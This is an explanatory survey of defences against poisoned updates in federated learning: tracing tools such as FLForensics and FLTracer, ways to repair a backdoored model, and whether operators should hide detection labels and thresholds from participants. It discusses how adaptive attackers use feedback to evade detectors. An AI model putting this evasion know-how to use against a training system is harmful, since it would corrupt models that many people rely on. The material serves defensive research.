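Some attackers in the experiments deliberately broke the theorem's assumptions. Whenever their backdoor still worked on more than half of its targets, FLForensics missed at most 10% of the malicious clients and wrongly flagged at most one honest client. It missed 35% of the malicious clients when a backdoor worked 20% of the time. Jia and colleagues conclude that escaping FLForensics makes an attack less effective or useless, but a backdoor that makes a car misread one stop sign in five is still dangerous.

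Tracing can also wrongly flag honest clients when the attack is weak. In a test where the backdoor worked only 12% of the time, FLForensics flagged 10 of the 80 honest clients. In another, a robust aggregation method called FLAME had already cut the backdoor's success rate to 9%, and FLForensics flagged 8 honest clients. A better defence during training may therefore make the later list of culprits less reliable, and an operator with a single misclassified input can't easily tell how strong the backdoor was.

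FLForensics has other limits:

- It does not work for untargeted attacks, because no input sets them off specifically.
- It needs clients to appear in the saved rounds. A phone that takes part once has only a one-in-ten chance of appearing if the server saves every tenth round.
- It trusts the reported input. Jia and colleagues leave for future work the possibility that someone crafts a misleading one, which a malicious client might do to shift the blame.

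### FLTracer, which traces during training

*FLTracer* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) also aims to establish who attacked and how, but it runs in every round of training and needs no misclassified input. The server records how each client behaves, removes the updates it classifies as malicious and combines the rest.

FLTracer examines four aspects of a client's update: the signs of its values, how those values rank among the clients', the part of the model that makes the final classification, and the earlier layers that pick out features of the input. It reduces each of the first three to one number per client and applies the same kind of rule as VADAF, flagging clients more than 2.5 times the typical spread (scaled to match a standard deviation) from the median. Zhang and colleagues treat a flagged client as 99.38% likely to be malicious. That figure is the share of a normal distribution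 that lies below 2.5 standard deviations, so it reflects how rarely an honest client is flagged. The chance that a flagged client is malicious also depends on how many attackers there are.

The test for backdoors uses the layers that pick out features. FLTracer first compares each client with the others in the same round and treats as candidates those whose layers follow a different pattern, especially the deeper layers. An honest client with unusual data can also end up among the candidates. FLTracer therefore predicts each candidate's current behaviour from its own past, using a standard forecasting method called a Kalman filter, and looks at the difference

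$$\Delta_i^t = D_i^t - \hat{D}_i^t$$

where $D_i^t$ describes how far client $i$ has moved from its usual pattern in round $t$, and $\hat{D}_i^t$ is the forecast. An honest client with unusual data is unusual in every round, so the forecast fits. A client that starts to plant a backdoor changes abruptly.

This works only for clients that have already taken part in training, because FLTracer fits its forecast to three earlier rounds. It also penalises honest clients whose data change suddenly, which Zhang and colleagues say they accept in order to keep poisoned data out. A hospital that replaced all its scanners halfway through training could be temporarily excluded.

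FLTracer has no formal guarantee comparable to that of FLForensics. In tests with heterogeneous data, it caught on average 99.1% of malicious clients in backdoor attacks and wrongly flagged 2.3% of honest ones. For untargeted attacks, the figures were 95.2% and 3.0%. DnC, which drops a preset number of updates, wrongly removed 18% of honest clients in the backdoor tests and 23% in the untargeted ones. FLTracer did worst against mislabelled training data on CIFAR-10, where it caught only 67.5% of malicious clients in one test. VADAF also had trouble with this kind of attack.

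FLTracer also infers the type of attack from the aspect of the update that looks abnormal. It identified the type correctly in 78% to 95% of cases, depending on the attack. Knowing the type would help an operator choose a remedy.

FLTracer flagged 8% of honest clients even when there was no attack. These false alarms did not harm the global model, whose accuracy rose slightly from 84.4% to 84.7%, but an operator who kept a list of flagged clients would have honest clients on it.

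Zhang and colleagues also tested attackers who knew how FLTracer works, some of whom also knew every honest client's update. The strongest of these backdoors worked 27% of the time after 100 rounds, and the others between 9% and 14%. Without a defence, most backdoors passed 90% within about 40 rounds. The attackers' knowledge helped them only a little, but because the paper gives no detection rates for these tests, it isn't clear whether FLTracer caught them or whether they had to weaken their updates so much that the backdoor barely worked.

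### Repairing the model

Waiting for honest training to erase a backdoor is a poor plan. In Zhang and colleagues' measurements, nearly all backdoors planted over several rounds took more than 200 rounds of clean training to disappear. The operator can't rely on restoring an earlier version of the model either, because nobody may know when the attack began.

The cheapest repair is subtraction. Zeng and colleagues take the final model $w_T$ and remove the updates that the suspected attackers sent in the attacked rounds:

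$$\hat{w} = \rho\left(w_T - \sum_{t \in T_a} \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{k \in A_t} \Delta w_t^k\right)$$

Here $T_a$ is the set of attacked rounds, $S_t$ is the set of clients in round $t$, and $A_t$ is the set of suspects among them. The factor $\rho$ rescales the result to make up for the missing updates. The clients don't need to do anything, since the server already holds every update.

Subtracting the malicious clients' updates leaves some of the damage in place. After the first attack, honest clients trained from a poisoned global model, and their updates would have been different if they had started from a clean one. Zeng and colleagues prove a limit on the error of their repair, but they measure that error against a model built from the updates honest clients actually sent, so the limit doesn't cover this effect.

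Retraining from scratch without the malicious clients avoids the problem, but every remaining client has to do all its work again. For phones this may be too much. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, offer a way to repeat the training with the server doing most of the work. The server must have saved the global model and all updates from every round. It removes the malicious clients, starts a new model and goes through the rounds again, estimating what each honest client would have sent:

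$$\hat{g}_t^i = g_t^i + H_t^i(\hat{w}_t - w_t)$$

In FedRecover, an update $g_t^i$ is the gradient of the client's loss. The server corrects the saved update for the difference between the old model $w_t$ and the new model $\hat{w}_t$ by adding $H_t^i(\hat{w}_t - w_t)$. The matrix $H_t^i$ describes how quickly the client's gradient changes as the model changes, and the server approximates it from past rounds. For example, suppose a model has one parameter, a client sent 0.30 when the parameter was 0.50, and the client's gradient changes by 2 per unit of the parameter. If the parameter is 0.40 in the new model, the estimated update is 0.30 + 2 × (0.40 − 0.50) = 0.10.

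Errors in the estimates could build up, so the server requests real updates from clients in the first and last few rounds, at regular intervals in between, and whenever an estimate looks too large. If it requested them in the first 25 and last 25 of 1,000 rounds and in every tenth round in between, clients would compute updates in 145 rounds and avoid about 85% of the work of retraining. Extra requests for large estimates would reduce the saving.

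| Repair | Data | Backdoor success, before and after | Accuracy, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subtraction (Zeng and colleagues) | Digits | 97.6% → 5.6% | 98.5% → 96.9% |
| Subtraction (Zeng and colleagues) | Clothing | 99.5% → 8.0% | 87.5% → 82.2% |
| Retraining after FLForensics (Jia and colleagues) | CIFAR-10 | 17.4% → 5.6% | 81.9% → 82.8% |
| FedRecover (Cao and colleagues) | Digits | 100% → 1% | 93% after repair |

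In the FedRecover test, which had 40 malicious clients, FedRecover gave the same final figures as retraining from scratch and saved the clients 88% of the work on average. Cao and colleagues prove that the recovered and retrained models stay close if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex, or roughly, shaped like a bowl with a single lowest point. Neural networks' loss functions normally aren't strongly convex, so the proof does not cover most of the models people would want to repair. Zhang and colleagues object that FedRecover also assumes that honest clients' data stay the same throughout training. Cao and colleagues leave attackers who adapt to the recovery process for future work.

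Repair can succeed even when the list of suspects is partly wrong. Zeng and colleagues removed most of the backdoor with a method that often flagged as many honest clients as attackers. The retrained CIFAR-10 model improved although FLForensics had missed 2 of the 20 malicious clients, and Cao and colleagues report that FedRecover matches retraining even if the detector misses some malicious clients and flags some honest ones. None of these results would justify suing a client based on such a list.

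### Identifying attackers early or late

| | FLTracer, during training | FLForensics, after training |
|---|---|---|
| Starts with | Every round | A misclassified input that someone has found |
| Attacks covered | Untargeted and backdoor | Targeted, including backdoor |
| Malicious clients missed | 0.9% (backdoor) and 4.8% (untargeted) on average | None in 13 of 15 tests, at most 12.5% |
| Honest clients wrongly flagged | 2.3% and 3.0% on average, 8% without an attack | At most 3.8% in the 15 main tests |

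FLTracer classifies a client separately in each round, while FLForensics classifies it once from its whole record, so their false-positive rates are not directly comparable, though they look similar. If an honest client had a 2.3% chance of being flagged in each of 20 independent rounds, it would have a 37% chance of being flagged at least once. FLTracer lets flagged clients return in later rounds, which is suitable for filtering, but an operator who wanted to expel a client would need to see a pattern of flags over many rounds.

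Identifying malicious clients only after training denies the attacker feedback it could use to avoid detection. With FLForensics alone, the server accepts malicious updates throughout training, so the attacker can see its backdoor working but learns nothing about how suspicious its updates look. The attacker in the earlier example collected about 100 verdicts on its 5 clients. If the operator announced labels only after tracing, that attacker would get five verdicts, too late to change any update to that model. Waiting helps less if the same clients go on to train another model, because the attacker can adjust its behaviour or return under new identities.

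FLForensics cannot begin until someone finds an input that the poisoned model misclassifies, and by then the model may already be in use. A car relying on it, for example, may have failed to stop at a junction. FLTracer, by contrast, keeps the backdoor out of the model when it works. An operator can use both, filtering updates during training and saving them in case the filter fails. Jia and colleagues found that FLForensics still labelled at least 92% of clients correctly on CIFAR-10 when the server had used robust aggregation.

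Saving updates can also take a lot of storage. On CIFAR-10, FLForensics needed 15 gigabytes to save 150 rounds of updates from 100 clients, even with a very small model. A model a thousand times larger would need about 15 terabytes, and FedRecover saves every round, while FLForensics saves every tenth. Fewer saved rounds may be enough. In one test, FLForensics made no mistakes with 50 saved rounds and wrongly flagged 3 of 80 honest clients with 10.

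The saved updates are also a privacy risk. Jia and colleagues point out that the added risk depends on when an intruder gains access to the server. An intruder who is there from the start can copy the updates as they arrive, whether or not the server saves them, but one who breaks in after training can get them only if the server kept them for tracing. An operator can limit this exposure by deleting the saved updates after a fixed period, but it then can't trace any backdoor discovered after the deletion.

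## The case for withholding detection results from participants

An operator can act on a detection result without telling the clients. The server drops the suspicious update, keeps any evidence it needs for tracing, and sends every client the next global model as usual. The argument for withholding results is that an attacker gets many attempts during training. A malicious organisation that takes part in all 200 rounds of a training run sends 200 updates, and if it learned whether each one was flagged before sending the next, it could use the early rounds to practise. It might lose little by doing so, since in *Visualizing the Shadows* attacks that began around round 70 of 200 did more damage than those that began earlier.

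Withholding detection results can hurt honest clients, because a hospital with mislabelled scans can't correct them if nobody tells it that the server keeps discarding its updates. Whether that harm is justified depends on how much each kind of disclosure would help an attacker, and on how much the attacker can find out anyway.

### What an attacker would learn from each disclosure

A label has two possible values, so it carries at most one bit of information, the answer to a single yes-or-no question. It carries less if the attacker could have guessed the answer. If the detector catches a malicious update with probability $p$, the average information in the label is

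$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. Against a detector that catches half of the attacker's updates, each label is worth a full bit. Against one that catches 95%, it is worth 0.29 bits, and against a perfect detector nothing. If rounds were independent, verdicts on all 200 of the malicious organisation's updates would amount to 200, 57 or 0 bits. Labels are therefore most worth hiding when the detector is mediocre. Bits measure information and not damage, though, and a single unexpected verdict could matter more than dozens of predictable ones.

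A list of all clients' labels would let an attacker calculate the detector's error rates, which the operator can only estimate because it doesn't know who is malicious. The attacker knows which clients it controls, so it could count how many of them the detector missed. Unless there is a second attacker, every other client labeled malicious is honest, so the attacker could also calculate how often the detector flags honest clients.

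Scores reveal more than labels. A score between 0 and 1, given to two decimal places, has 101 possible values and can carry up to 6.7 bits. It can also change while the label stays the same, so an attacker whose every update is labeled "malicious" could still learn from the score whether the latest attempt came closer to passing.

Knowing a detector's threshold helps an attacker little unless they also have the scoring rule and its inputs, which for many detectors are the other clients' updates. The attacker could also learn from those updates how honest clients behave in that round, but few operators would deliberately disclose such private data.

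### Whether more knowledge brings more damage

Existing experiments give only indirect evidence of how much such knowledge helps an attacker. In their 2025 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested eight model-poisoning attacks that assume different amounts of it. Two need only the attacker's own clients. Five require the attacker to see honest clients' updates. One uses the pooled data and updates of colluding clients, along with knowledge of the server's defence or a guess at it.

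The table shows how accurate the global model remained, averaged over the benchmark's defences, two training algorithms, and both similar and heterogeneous data. Lower accuracy means more damage.

| Attacker's knowledge | Number of attacks | Accuracy on digits | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | – | 95.1% | 71.2% |
| Its own clients only | 2 | 57.9% to 66.5% | 50.3% to 54.2% |
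| Honest clients' updates | 5 | 56.4% to 93.7% | 65.5% to 70.1% |
| Colluding clients' data and updates, and the defence or a guess at it | 1 | 60.9% | 50.5% |

On CIFAR-10, both of the least-informed attacks did more damage than any of the five that used honest clients' updates. On the digits, having more information helped attackers in some conditions. When clients' data was heterogeneous, one of the better-informed attacks cut accuracy to about 25%, while the least-informed attacks never got it below 42%. The same better-informed attack left accuracy at around 90% when clients had similar data.

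These averages probably understate how much knowledge helps an attacker. Zhang and colleagues note that defences built on robust statistics, such as Krum or the median, effectively stop the two simplest attacks, but the averages also include weaker defences. One of the better-informed attacks did poorly on CIFAR-10 because its main setting needed manual tuning. Above all, the benchmark compares different attacks, so it doesn't measure what the same attacker would gain from knowing more.

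A closer comparison comes from *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations* (Krauß and Dmitrienko, 2023), which simulated 20 clients, nine of them malicious, training on CIFAR-10. The attacker knew the server's code, including the details of the defence. In two scenarios the malicious clients poisoned the same share of their data, but in one they also adapted to FoolsGold, an older defence that looks for clients whose updates are suspiciously alike. Under FoolsGold, the backdoor worked on 1.9% of its target inputs without the adaptation and 63.5% with it, the same rate the attacker achieved against no defence.

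Krauß and Dmitrienko's own defence, MESAS, held the backdoor to 2.0% in both scenarios. It checks six properties of each client's model, chosen so that disguising one tends to disturb another. Knowing the defence thus helped attackers a great deal against FoolsGold but not measurably against MESAS, although Krauß and Dmitrienko ran the test themselves. In FLTracer's tests, attackers who knew the defence also gained fairly little.

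Results like these are hard to combine across papers. Krauß and Dmitrienko complain that most defences have been tested against an "adaptive attacker", but that papers define the term differently. Their own attacker can disguise several properties of an update at once, while others only change when they attack. A defence that "withstands adaptive attackers" in one paper may never have been tested against the kind that defeated its rival in another. An attacker who has read the server's code also still doesn't have the labels that the code produced in the last round.

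### Defences that depend on keeping something secret

Some designers state openly which facts the attacker must not have. Al Mallah, López and colleagues (2021), in *Untargeted Poisoning Attack Detection in Federated Learning via Behavior Attestation*, proposed attestedFL, which compares each client with its own past. They reason that an honest client improves at the task as training goes on, while a client that only wants to disrupt training does not. The server checks whether the client's model approaches the global model and whether its successive models grow more alike. It also tests the client's model on a small validation dataset. If $E_j^t$ is the error of client $j$'s model on that dataset in round $t$, the server follows the change

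$$E_j^{t+1} - E_j^t$$

and rejects the client if its error keeps rising. A client whose error merely stays level passes, so that one with unusual data doesn't fail just because the server's examples differ from its own.

Al Mallah and colleagues concede that this validation test fails against an attacker who has the dataset. An operator could give the dataset away by accident, for instance by displaying examples that a client's model got wrong. The dataset might also never have been secret. Al Mallah and colleagues suggest that a server without suitable data could collect some from similar sources, and if those sources are public, an attacker may be able to find them too.

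Al Mallah and colleagues maintain that attestedFL as a whole would still catch an attacker who knows about the defence, or at least limit how often each malicious client could attack. Their experiments only partly support this. The adaptive attackers they tested differed mainly in timing. Some attacked throughout, some behaved well at first, and some switched at random between honest and malicious behaviour. The validation test alone improved accuracy by 7% to 67% against these attackers. But none of the attackers had the validation data, and the researchers leave deliberate attempts to subvert the defence for future work.

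*Backdoors Leave Structural Traces* (Subramanian, Khan and Islam, September 2026) presents FedMAST, a more recent design that separates what may be public from what must stay secret. It assumes an attacker who knows the method but cannot see honest clients' current updates, the current thresholds or the server's records of past behaviour. The method's default settings and code are public, but they don't determine the thresholds. For several of its scores, FedMAST calculates a new threshold each round with the same kind of rule as VADAF, adding 4.45 times the scores' median distance from their median to the median itself. If five clients score 1, 2, 3, 4 and 10, the median is 3, the median distance is 1 and the threshold is 7.45, so the last client exceeds it. If they score 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, the threshold is 14.9 and the same score of 10 passes. An attacker can therefore know the formula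 without knowing the threshold, unless the operator publishes that round's scores or threshold.

FedMAST also keeps a running score for each client to track gradual changes in the structure of its updates. After each appearance, the new score is 0.7 times the old one plus 0.3 times the latest result. A client with a result of 0 in its first appearance and 1 in the next four would have a running score of 0.76. The server starts checking this score at a client's fifth appearance, around round 50 for a typical client in the main experiments, where the server picked 10 of 100 clients per round. A client fails only if its score is above both 0.5 and the 85th percentile of all clients with enough appearances, so the outcome again depends on figures that the server does not share.

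Subramanian and colleagues tested FedMAST for 200 rounds on CIFAR-10 against an attacker who knew the method but had to estimate what honest updates looked like. FedMAST rejected every malicious update, and the backdoor worked on about 1% of its target inputs in the last 100 rounds, compared with 26% under FLAME and at least 98% under plain averaging and two other defences.

Subramanian and colleagues did not test FedMAST with its secrets revealed, but another of their experiments gives a rough idea of how much revealing them could matter. When they switched off the running score, FedMAST caught 30% of malicious updates in a different attack, down from nearly 100%, and the backdoor's success rose from 1% to 24%. An attacker who learned enough from the server's records to evade the running score might gain about as much, though it might also have to weaken its attack to do so. They leave attackers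 who target these records for future work, along with attackers who return under new identities, so it is not yet known how much FedMAST's results depend on its secrets.

### How an operator's view can reach an attacker

Withholding results from participants is hard in practice. An operator who expels a client can hardly avoid telling it. Kuo and colleagues found contracts with penalties in every federation they studied, and such contracts presumably require the operator to say what the client did. A single notice at the end of a client's membership is of little use to that client, but is more useful to an attacker who controls several clients, because the others can continue.

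If the server silently drops suspicious updates each round, it avoids telling clients that they were flagged, but honest clients also don't learn that their updates were rejected. In the FedMAST experiments, the holders of five of the client datasets made up 6.5% of honest clients' appearances but received 33% of the wrongful rejections. The server rejected their updates 69% of the time, compared with 13.5% for honest clients overall. A hospital in that position would be wasting most of its training. The operator could ask it to check its data, but doing so would reveal the detection result.

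Displaying detection labels on a shared dashboard would give every member of a consortium, including any attacker, the complete list of flagged clients. The prototype in *Extending FAIR Principles with Observability for Trustworthy Federated Learning* shows participants scores about one another in this way, but those scores concern data catalogues, not poisoned updates.

A public ledger of client reputations would create a similar problem and make the record permanent. Even publishing only an average over many rounds can reveal individual results. Suppose the ledger used the same weights as FedMAST's running score and a client's published figure rose from 0.60 to 0.72. The latest result must have been (0.72 − 0.7 × 0.60) / 0.3 = 1. Anyone who knew the weights could recover every round's result from the second entry onwards. Rounding the figures or publishing them rarely would make this harder.

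Some systems involve participants in detection. *Shielding Collaborative Learning* (2019) delegates the task to clients, who evaluate how well updates perform, because clients have real data to test on and the server usually has none. The scheme is also meant to work with heterogeneous data, and it withstood the poisoning attacks known at the time. But the server has to send updates, or models made from them, to other clients, and one of these evaluators could be malicious. The operator of such a system also can't withhold the evaluations from the clients that produce them.

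The remaining risk is that insiders entitled to see a secret detector's results will pass them on, especially where the coordinator is also a client. The operator can only limit who has access and log who looked at what.

### What secrecy still protects

Attackers still get some feedback when the operator withholds detection results. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) shows that they can infer from the published global model alone whether the server accepted their update. The operator can't withhold the global model as well, because clients need it for the next round.

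However, an attacker's inference can be wrong, which makes it less informative than a disclosed label. Suppose the server accepts half of an attacker's updates and the attacker guesses correctly 80% of the time. Each guess then carries $1 - H(0.2) = 0.28$ bits, so the attacker needs between three and four rounds to learn as much as it would from one disclosed label. Over 200 rounds, withholding labels slows the attacker but doesn't stop it. Withholding would help more in a federation that trains for only 20 rounds, or in one made up of phones that each take part once.

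The global model also mixes all the accepted updates. If an attacker has four clients in a round and the server accepts updates from two of them, there are six possible pairs. The attacker may be able to tell that some of its poisoned updates were accepted without knowing which pair, whereas detection labels would identify the pair.

The published model doesn't directly show where the threshold lay, how close an update came to it, what the server has stored about each client, or which honest clients the server wrongly rejected. The case for secrecy is therefore stronger for scores, thresholds and the full list of labels than for a client's own label, which an attacker can partly work out. An honest participant also needs its own label to fix its data.

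### The missing experiment

None of the studies described so far varies what the server discloses while keeping the attacker and the defence the same. Such a study may exist, but the usual evidence for withholding comes from experiments that change the attack, the defence or the attacker's knowledge of the method.

The comparison would need at least four conditions:

| Condition | What the attacker receives after each round | What the difference from the previous condition would measure |
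|---|---|---|
| Global model only | The next global model | – |
| Own labels | Also the labels of its own clients | The cost of telling clients their own results |
| All labels | Also the labels of all other clients | The cost of a shared dashboard |
| Scores | Also the scores of all clients | The cost of showing how close each client came to the threshold |

The attacker should have the same clients, poisoned data and knowledge of the method in all four groups of runs. Researchers would also have to put equal effort into each version of the attack, because an attacker who uses the detection labels poorly would make disclosure look harmless. A fifth group with randomly shuffled labels would show whether any gain came from the information in the labels or from changing the attack more often.

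How much an attacker learns from the labels also depends on the defence. FedMAST rejected every malicious update in its main test, so an attacker there would receive the same label every time and learn nothing from it. FLAME accepted 41% of malicious updates in that test, so each label would give the attacker almost one bit of information. A fair experiment would include both kinds of defence and record the backdoor's success, the share of malicious updates accepted, the number of honest clients rejected and the accuracy of the global model.

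The experiment would take a manageable amount of computing time. In the same test, the backdoor's success rate under FLAME varied from round to round with a standard deviation of 16 percentage points. If separate runs varied by about as much, researchers would need around 40 runs per condition for an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. Testing one defence under four conditions would therefore take 160 runs. A FedMAST run took 107 minutes on average, and at that speed a single machine would finish in 12 days.

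If attackers who saw their own labels did barely better than those who saw only the global model, operators could tell each client its own result and let honest clients repair their data. If attackers did much better only when they saw all labels or scores, operators could still tell each client its own result but would have good reason not to use shared dashboards and reputation ledgers during training.

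## The case that a defence should hold when attackers know it

An operator who relies on a secret detection rule is vulnerable as soon as someone leaks it. Programmers, contractors and former staff all know how the server works, and designing a new detector can take months. Kerckhoffs's principle addresses the same problem in cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy obtains everything except the key, and that its users should be able to change the key whenever they like.

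Modern encryption follows this advice. Anyone can look up how the AES cipher works, but an attacker still faces at least 2¹²⁸ possible keys. If a key leaks, its owner picks a new random key and keeps using the same cipher.

By analogy, designers of federated defences should assume that attackers have read the code, and rely only on defences that still work when they have. However, few detectors have a secret that protects them as well as a key protects a cipher. attestedFL needs a secret validation dataset, which an operator can't easily replace after a leak. FedMAST's secret thresholds do change every round, but each detection result reveals which side of them an update fell on, whereas a good cipher reveals practically nothing about its key, however many messages the attacker intercepts.

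### Swire's model of when disclosure helps

Computer security experts say there is "no security through obscurity", but soldiers learn that "loose lips sink ships". In *A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security*, the legal scholar Peter Swire (2004) reconciles these slogans by asking how much a disclosure helps attackers and how much it helps defenders, which gives four cases. He wrote 12 years before McMahan and colleagues coined the term "federated learning", so the examples in the table apply his model to a field it wasn't made for.

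| | Helps defenders little | Helps defenders a lot |
|---|---|---|
| **Helps attackers little** | Public domain: the fact that the server screens updates | Open source: a sound decision rule that outside experts can check |
| **Helps attackers a lot** | Military: this round's scores and thresholds | Information sharing: a client's own label, which an honest client could use to repair its data |

The open-source view assumes that disclosure gives attackers little help, improves the design of the defence and spreads good defences to others who need them. These assumptions are plausible for a decision rule, because researchers can find its flaws before an attacker does and other federations can adopt it. They are much less plausible for a list of the clients flagged in round 80, since other federations would learn almost nothing from it.

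Swire concludes that secrecy suits organisations that can authenticate their defenders and order them to improve the defence, while disclosure suits cases where many outsiders need the information and it can't be given only to the friendly ones. Both conditions partly apply to a federation. The operator can tell a few known staff which clients have been flagged as malicious, and the staff can act on this without the clients' help. But an honest hospital with mislabelled scans is an outsider that needs the information, and the operator can't be certain it isn't an attacker.

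Evidence from software security shows that disclosure can help both attackers and defenders. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* found that full disclosure of software flaws made attacks spread faster and reach more targets than limited disclosure did. A London School of Economics post on the research adds that the attacks also ended sooner and that their total number was about the same, which suggests that defenders put countermeasures in place faster. The result supports publishing flaws in a detector's rule, since designers can fix them, though nobody can issue a fix once a client's label is disclosed.

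### The model applied to 200 rounds

Swire argues that secrecy works best against a first attack and loses its value when attackers can probe a defence repeatedly and easily. He calls a defence "unique" to the extent that each attack on it resembles a first attack. The value of secrecy therefore depends on how well the defence stops the first attack, how many attacks there are, how much attackers learn from each one, whether they share what they learn, and whether the defender can change the defence between attacks. The table applies these factors to two kinds of federation.

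| Factor | An organisation that joins all 200 rounds | Phones that each join once |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a first attack | The server has no history of the client yet | The same, for every phone |
| Number of attacks | Up to 200 per client | One per phone |
| Learning from each | At most one bit per disclosed label, less from the global model | The same, but too late for that phone to use |
| Sharing | Complete among clients of one attacker | Matters only if one attacker controls many phones |
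| Changing the defence | New thresholds each round, a new method rarely | The same |

Secrecy is thus poor protection in a training run of 200 rounds, at least when the same organisations take part throughout. Suppose a detector stops 95% of malicious updates and the attacker learns nothing. About 10 of 200 still get through, and the chance that the server stops them all is about 1 in 28,000. Now suppose the attacker learns enough from disclosed labels in the first 100 rounds to halve the detector's success rate in the other 100, to 47.5%. About 58 then get through. Withholding the labels would have stopped 48 more malicious updates, but the 10 that remained may be enough for a backdoor. If the detector's success rate didn't depend on what the attacker knew, withholding the labels would have made no difference to the number stopped.

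The hard part is estimating how much attackers learn. In *Swire on Disclosure*, Shostack warns that defenders who underestimate this make bad decisions, because they expect attackers to need weeks for something that takes much less time. Swire agreed in a reply that it is often hard to estimate.

The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) raised a different objection on the Full Disclosure mailing list. He argued that Swire's model confuses two meanings of "attacking" a program: analysing one's own copy, which a researcher can do without limit, and breaking into a machine that someone else runs. He also complained that Swire never showed that uniqueness matters or defined what makes secrecy "effective".

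Aitel's distinction applies here. An attacker who has a detector's published code can run it privately thousands of times without the operator knowing. But the attacker's copy lacks the current updates of honest clients and any records the server keeps, so its results may differ from those of the operator's detector. The attacker gets only 200 chances to compare the two. If the server disclosed its labels, the attacker could see where the copy is wrong.

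Adding defences may protect a federation better than hiding the existing one. In *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, Lohn (2026) mathematically analyses attacks in which AI makes each of many attempts different or lets attackers learn from successes and failures. He finds that small increases in the number or quality of defences can make up for exponential growth on the attackers' side. For example, suppose a training run faces 200 attempts and each layer of defence independently stops 90% of those that reach it. On average, one layer lets 20 through, two let 2 through, and three let through one attempt every five runs. Layers that share a weakness provide much less protection, since an attack that passes one will probably pass the next.

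### When hiding a classifier makes it less accurate

Some research goes further than Kerckhoffs and finds that secrecy can make a classifier worse. *Strategic Classification in the Dark* (Ghalme, Nair and colleagues, 2021) considers a bank that approves or refuses loans. Applicants can improve their figures without becoming more likely to repay, for example by holding several credit cards. A bank that expects this can set a stricter rule, which good applicants can meet by improving their figures but bad applicants can't. If the bank hides the rule, applicants guess it from their friends' results and adjust to their guess.

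Let $h(x)$ be the correct decision for applicant $x$, $f$ the bank's rule and $\hat{f}$ the applicant's guess at it. Write $\Delta_f(x)$ for the figures the applicant submits when responding to $f$. The price of opacity is the error rate under the hidden rule minus the error rate under the revealed one:

$$\Pr\big[h(x) \neq f(\Delta_{\hat f}(x))\big] - \Pr\big[h(x) \neq f(\Delta_f(x))\big]$$

A positive price means that the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published its rule.

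Even a very good guess at a secret threshold can cause many mistakes. Suppose that a bank lends to applicants who score at least 2, that scores follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, that applicants above 0 would repay, and that anyone can raise their score by up to 2 points. If the bank publishes the threshold, everyone above 0 reaches 2 and gets a loan. If applicants believe the threshold is 1.9, those between 0 and 1.9 raise their scores to exactly 1.9, and those between 1.9 and 2 do nothing. The bank refuses all of them, 48% of applicants, although thresholds of 1.9 and 2 would give different decisions for only 0.6% of unadjusted scores. If applicants believe the threshold is 2.1, only those between 0 and 0.1, 4% of applicants, lose out, because they think they can't reach it.

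Ghalme and colleagues prove a condition under which the price must be positive. Let $E$ be the set of applicants whose result depends on whether they respond to the real rule or to their guess. The price is positive if

$$\Pr[x \in E] > 2\,\Pr\big[h(x) \neq f(\Delta_f(x))\big]$$

which means that secrecy changes the result of more than twice as many applicants as the open rule gets wrong. The proof is short. Secrecy creates errors for some people in $E$ and corrects errors for the rest, so the price is the size of $E$ minus twice the number of corrections. Secrecy can't correct more errors than the open rule made. If an open rule misjudges 5% of applicants and secrecy changes the result for 12%, the price is at least 2 percentage points.

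The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Hiding the rule can also make the bank more accurate, as it did in one simulated population with two overlapping groups, regardless of how many examples applicants saw.

In the main simulation, which matches the example above, keeping the classifier secret lowered its accuracy by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen very few decisions. The loss levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100. Ghalme and colleagues then used 20,222 loan requests from Prosper, a lending website. When applicants had few examples to learn from, their wrong guesses lowered the classifier's accuracy by about 9 points, and even with 4,096 examples the loss was about 4 points. Applicants with few friends on the site would have been harmed most. The study simulated how applicants would change their figures, and it measured accuracy against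 Prosper's own credit grades rather than actual repayments.

The bank example does not show that a federation should reveal its detector's rule or results. Everyone in $E$ passes when the rule is public and fails when it is hidden. For the bank, this includes many good applicants who have to game the rule to pass. In a federation, honest clients normally just train on their data and send the result, whatever the detector's threshold is. If only attackers adjust their updates, $E$ consists entirely of attackers, so the price of opacity is zero or negative and the same mathematics supports secrecy.

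A loan applicant acts alone and wants one loan, whereas poisoners can pool results from many clients over many rounds to improve their guesses. A wrong approval costs the bank one bad debt, but a single backdoor affects everyone who uses the model. The bank model also leaves out applicants who become more creditworthy, and a hospital does the equivalent of this when it learns its label and corrects its scans.

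Ghalme and colleagues show that a bank can again learn a good rule if it knows how applicants will respond to the hidden one. Secrecy causes trouble because the bank no longer knows what it is defending against. A federated operator has the same problem when it tests a detector against attackers who know nothing about it, because real attackers may have learned something. Testing against an attacker who knows the defence removes the uncertainty about how much attackers know.

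### MixTailor's random choice of rule

A designer can also give the server a secret that works like a key. In *MixTailor* (Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues, 2022), the server keeps a pool of robust aggregation rules and picks one at random each round, after the updates have arrived. The attacker may know every rule in the pool and every honest client's update, but not the random number that decides which rule the server will use. The operator replaces this number every round with no extra effort.

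The idea works only if different rules have different weaknesses. Suppose an attack fools $q$ of the $M$ rules, so that on average they move the model in a harmful direction, while the others still move it in a helpful one. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues prove that the model moves in a helpful direction on average if

$$\frac{M}{q} > 1 + \frac{\lambda L}{\beta}$$

Here $\lambda$ is the greatest average length of a step from a fooled rule, and $L$ is the steepest slope of the loss. Their product limits the harm from a fooled rule, and $\beta$ is the least progress that any of the other rules makes. On average, the fooled rules together do at most $q\lambda L$ of harm and the others make at least $(M-q)\beta$ of progress, and the inequality requires the progress to exceed the harm. In a pool of four with one fooled rule, MixTailor tolerates harm up to three times the progress of a sound rule.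 If the attack fools two of the four, the harm from each must be smaller than the progress of a sound rule.

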